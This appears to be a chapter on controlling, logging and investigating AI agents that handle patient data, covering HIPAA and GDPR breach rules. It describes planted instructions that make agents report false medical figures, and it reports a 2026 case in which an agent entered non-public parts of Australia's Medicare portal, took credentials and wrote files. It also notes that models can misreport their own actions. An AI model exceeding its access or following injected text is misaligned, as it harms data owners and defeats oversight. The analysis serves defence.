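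Labels can also be wrong because people write the rules for them. In GAAP, someone has to describe what each tool does with the data it receives. If the description of a shared folder says that only the group can open it, but forty other people also can, the software will enforce the wrong rule. If too much is labelled, researchers whose work is constantly blocked may loosen the rules.

Many systems ask a person to approve any transfer that the rules don't cover. GAAP showed its users 1.5 questions per task on average, and would have shown 3.8 if it hadn't saved earlier answers. Frequent questions encourage people to agree without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

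According to Hyrax's second-hand account of Anthropic's results, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89%. These results come from programming, and Anthropic sells the product, but there is little reason to expect busy medical researchers to be much more attentive.

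Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they noticed a danger, but they do seem to read the plans. The cancer group would therefore do better to have a person review the whole program before it runs, and the report at the end, than to ask for approval at every step.

The controls are weakest against false results. In Kearns's experiment, 32 of the 35 attacks that still worked changed the reported likelihood or diagnosis of Covid-19. A sentence planted in a paper could make the reading model enter a median survival of 30 months instead of 14, and the report would wrongly suggest that the hospital's patients die early. Egress control and information flow control would both allow this, because no patient data would leak.

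Kearns suggests having software copy figures from trusted tools straight into the report and check the model's text against them, but hasn't tested this. The cancer group's program already copies in the survival figures for the group's own patients. Figures from published papers still depend on the model that reads them, so someone has to check those figures against the papers.

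## Detecting a leak and notifying those affected

Any of these controls can fail, and the hospital then has to work out what happened and whom to tell. It can do so only if it was already keeping the right records.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose a stranger emails the cancer group's hospital and attaches six rows from the table of 1,200 patients. The rows may have come from the agent, a member of staff or a stolen laptop. An investigator needs to answer five questions about the agent.

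| Question | Record that would answer it | Problem if the record is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who started the task? | The person's name and the exact request | A misled agent looks the same as a person misusing one |
| What did the agent read? | A saved copy of every page, paper and note | Nobody can look for planted text |
| Which records did it open? | A database log that lists each patient | The hospital may have to assume it opened all 1,200 |
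| What did it send, and where? | The full text of every outgoing request | A network log often shows only the destination and the amount of data |
| Whose account did it use? | A separate account for the agent, linked to a person | The log names the wrong culprit |

Usually, the database logs queries, the agent's software logs tool calls, and the network logs connections. An investigator can match entries from the three logs by time if only one agent was running, but not reliably if twenty were. Matching is easier if the software gives each task a number and attaches it to every entry for that task in all three logs.

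The group needs its own copies of the web pages the agent reads because an attacker could delete the planted text an hour later. Saving only a hash, a short code calculated from a page's contents, takes less space. A hash can confirm that a copy found elsewhere is identical, but it can't be used to restore the page.

Logs are better evidence of what an agent accessed than its answers, since it can open identifiers and never mention them. Asking the agent what it did is also unreliable, because a language model can give a plausible account that doesn't match its tool calls, and any planted text still in the conversation could influence that account.

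Detailed logs are also a privacy risk because they can contain much of the data the agent handled. The hospital can reduce that risk by logging a code for each patient instead of the contents of each row. It still has to keep outgoing messages in full to find out whether they contained anything private. The agent shouldn't be able to change or delete any of these logs.

### When an agent uses a clinician's login

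Many of these questions become harder to answer if the agent logs in as a clinician. Suppose the hospital's log shows that an oncologist opened 900 records in four minutes at 2 a.m. Nobody reads that fast, so software was probably involved. But the log doesn't show whether the oncologist asked for all 900, or asked for ten and the agent opened the rest on its own. If the agent opened the rest on its own, the log also doesn't show whether it misjudged the task or followed an injected instruction.

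The hospital's response would depend on what caused the leak. The hospital might discipline an oncologist who had no reason to open the records, or restrict the tools of an agent that misjudged its task. If the cause was an instruction planted in a paper, other hospitals whose agents read that paper would need a warning.

A slower agent is harder to notice, because thirty records opened over an afternoon look like a clinician's ordinary work. Some hospitals use software that compares each person's activity with their usual pattern, but if the agent has used the clinician's login for months, its activity is part of that pattern. A shared login also makes an agent harder to stop, because suspending the account locks the clinician out too, perhaps in the middle of a shift.

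The remedy is to give the agent its own account, with its own permissions, and to log both the agent and the person it is working for. HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic PHI, requires a unique name or number for each user so that the hospital can track who did what. The rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access and doesn't mention AI agents, so a hospital could argue that an agent doesn't need its own identifier. But sharing a clinician's login with an agent defeats the purpose of the requirement, because the hospital can't tell from the login which of them acted.

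### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that one of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI intended the model to use published statistics, but it had difficulty finding the figure.

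The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with statistics on Australia's national health insurance system. Neither OpenAI nor the government has reported an injected instruction. OpenAI says the agent was still looking for the spending figure.

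In November, at a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on them. The table adds the 22 September date from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, and the 24 September date from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

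| Date (Australian time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in UTC, the date most reports use) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
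| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a flaw |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident |

OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about the incident until nine days later.

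In that email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Eighteen days later, on 28 September, it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Gibson reports that the company still maintained that the model had accessed no individual patient records, but now acknowledged that the model had retrieved credentials. This change matters because credentials can sometimes give access to other systems.

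The government hasn't publicly disputed the finding about patients. Albanese said on 24 September that there was no evidence the agent had accessed personal information, though investigations were continuing. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that Albanese also said the agent had written files to an internal server, which OpenAI did not publicly confirm at the time. OpenAI had already mentioned a small test file in its email to the agency, and it confirmed on 28 September that the model had written files.

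Albanese complained mainly about the delay and the choice of a general mailbox. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the parliamentary hearing on 6 October where OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated".

### Why nobody noticed sooner

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, and found it only because it was reviewing old activity after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Services Australia didn't find it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

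Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that if a laboratory with OpenAI's resources can't see what its agent is doing in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. As a security firm, Manifold benefits from that advice, but the timeline supports it.

OpenAI could reconstruct the incident because it had kept records of what its agents did. It said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised chips. By October, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted in ways nobody intended. A hospital would have far less data to search, but it could carry out such a review only if it had kept records of its agents' actions.

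Automatic alarms can shorten the delay in detecting a leak, but when leaks are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose a hospital's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month and one task leaks data. An alarm that catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of other tasks will go off about 100 times, and at most one of those alarms will be real. Someone has to check them all, which is much quicker with complete logs.

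Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon also told the hearing staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Kwon thought in retrospect that going directly to government officials would have been better. Hospitals and their suppliers can avoid this problem by agreeing on named contacts in advance.

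OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately. It is also reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025 and has added network restrictions and monitoring. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". The government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, and both companies said they would welcome that requirement.

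The incident is only partly comparable to a leak from a hospital, because the agent came from outside and the portal published statistics rather than patient records. However, an agent inside a hospital might be even harder to detect because it would already have permission to open records.

### HIPAA's rules on audits and breaches

The Security Rule requires hospitals to have audit controls that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic PHI, and to review those records regularly. The rule doesn't list what a log must contain, so a hospital could record every query an agent makes without saving the web page that prompted it.

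If someone acquires, opens, uses or discloses PHI in a way that HIPAA's Privacy Rule doesn't permit, the hospital must presume that a breach has occurred. It can rebut the presumption by showing a low probability that the PHI was compromised. Its risk assessment must cover at least four factors:

- what the PHI included, and how easily someone could identify the patients from it;
- who used the PHI or received it;
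- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk, for example by getting reliable assurance that the recipient deleted the data.

The duty to notify doesn't apply to some good-faith mistakes by staff or to data encrypted to HHS's standard. The encryption exception rarely covers a leak through an agent, because the agent has to read the data unencrypted.

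Because the hospital has the burden of proof, without an adequate log it may have to notify everyone whose records the agent could have opened. If the log shows that the agent opened 40 patients' records, the hospital can limit its assessment to those 40. Access can be a breach even if no data leave the hospital. HHS has explained that uses of PHI beyond the minimum necessary may qualify as breaches and need the same risk assessment.

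The hospital must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after it discovers the breach. A hospital that has all the facts after a week shouldn't wait for the deadline. If the breach affects 500 or more patients, the hospital must also notify HHS within the same period. If more than 500 affected patients live in one state, it must also notify the news media. It can report smaller breaches to HHS once a year.

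A breach counts as discovered on the first day the hospital knows about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. So a hospital that never checked its agent's logs can't safely assume that the notification period starts when an outsider emails it about the breach.

A company that handles PHI for a hospital, called a business associate, has up to 60 days to tell the hospital about a breach. If the company acts under the hospital's control, so that the law treats it as the hospital's agent, the hospital's own 60 days start when the company discovers the breach. Otherwise, they start when the company tells the hospital, so patients might wait as long as

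60 + 60 = 120 days.

Hospitals can prevent this by requiring much faster notice in their contracts.

In January 2025, HHS published a proposal to strengthen the Security Rule. Among other changes, it would require hospitals to inventory the technology that handles electronic PHI, map how the data move, and encrypt the data with few exceptions. An inventory would help with agents because a hospital can't monitor an agent it doesn't know about. The proposal isn't binding unless HHS issues a final rule, so hospitals should check its current status before relying on it.

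### The EU's 72-hour rule

Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. In medical research, this is often the hospital or university. A controller must report a personal data breach to its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must usually also tell the people affected.

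Seventy-two hours is rarely enough to reconstruct everything an agent did, but the GDPR allows a controller to send the information in stages. The hospital could report on the third day that an agent had sent patient data to an unknown website, and supply the number of patients later. Kwon drew a similar lesson from the Medicare incident.

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR governed that incident, but it illustrates how much their time limits differ. OpenAI's 29 days would have met HIPAA's 60-day limit, though perhaps not its duty to avoid unreasonable delay. The same 29 days is almost ten times the GDPR's limit.

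The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the EU time limit to 96 hours and require a report to the regulator only when the risk is high.

### If someone identifies the patients later

HIPAA's breach rule covers only PHI. If the cancer group's table was properly de-identified, the hospital has no duty under that rule to tell the 1,200 patients that an agent sent it to a stranger. A table with exact admission dates or full ZIP codes is still PHI, even though hospitals may share it with researchers as a "limited data set" under an agreement, so leaking it can be a breach.

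The stranger might later identify the man with the rare tumour. HIPAA doesn't bind the stranger, and nothing in the breach rule would turn the earlier loss into a breach. On the most natural reading, the hospital would still have no duty under HIPAA to notify the man, although he would have suffered the harm the law is meant to prevent. State law or the hospital's contracts may require more, and the hospital can choose to tell him anyway.

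His lawyer could argue that the table was never properly de-identified. A single successful match doesn't prove this, because both of HIPAA's methods accept a small remaining risk. The argument would be stronger if the hospital had known the table could identify him, or had given the agent web search after an expert assumed the agent wouldn't have it. If the table was PHI all along, the loss would be presumed a breach, and the 60 days would run from when the hospital knew or should have known of it.

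If the hospital's own agent matches a de-identified row to a patient, the row becomes PHI again. If an unauthorised person then reads the agent's notes, that may be a breach. It is less clear whether the match itself is a breach when only approved researchers see it. The exceptions for good-faith mistakes cover staff and other people acting under the hospital's authority, and HHS wrote them before agents could make such mistakes.

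The problem arises less often under the GDPR. A table of coded records is still personal data for a hospital that keeps the key, so the hospital has to assess the leak at once. The risk may be lower because the stranger doesn't have the key, but the hospital can't assume there is no risk.

### Who is responsible

An agent isn't a legal person, so responsibility falls on the people and organisations involved. Whoever planted the instruction may be the most to blame but also the hardest to find. The others are the hospital, the researcher, the company that provides the agent and the company that runs the model.

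Some of their duties under HIPAA are settled:

- The hospital must make sure that patients are notified, even if a supplier caused the breach. It can pay the supplier to send the letters but remains responsible for them.
- An agent provider that handles PHI for the hospital is a business associate. It needs a contract with the hospital, must follow the Security Rule itself, and can face penalties from HHS.
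- A model company that receives PHI from the agent provider is also a business associate. If it only supplies a model that the hospital runs on its own computers, and never receives PHI, it generally isn't one.
- A researcher employed by the hospital counts as part of its workforce. HHS's civil penalties normally fall on the hospital, which must have a policy for disciplining staff who break its rules.

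HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so they must rely on other laws, such as state negligence law. Under the GDPR, patients can claim compensation from a controller. They can also claim from a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf, if it broke its own duties or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. If several organisations are liable for the same harm, a patient can recover the full amount from any of them, and that organisation can then seek a share from the others.

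It is much less settled who is at fault when a model follows planted text. A hospital could argue that the model company sold a product for use with patient data even though it had a known weakness. The company could reply that it had published warnings about the weakness, and that the hospital chose to give one agent private records, untrusted documents and a way to send data out. Both could be partly right. A court would probably consider what each knew and which precautions were reasonable. Contracts may decide whether the hospital or the model company pays, but they don't remove the hospital's duties to its patients.

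The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It could make a developer liable without proof of fault for some kinds of harm, such as a medically recognised psychological injury. A loss of privacy alone doesn't qualify, so the directive would not help most patients whose data leaked.

The Medicare incident raises a similar question in criminal law. Albanese sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Many computer offences require intent, and OpenAI says it didn't intend the agent to enter the portal. Prosecutors might therefore struggle to charge anyone, even though a person who did the same thing deliberately could face charges.

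Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, was sceptical of AI companies' calls for new regulation. White reports that Kind told an online event that the companies may not realise how far existing law regulates them, and that they have largely ignored how cybersecurity rules apply to their work.
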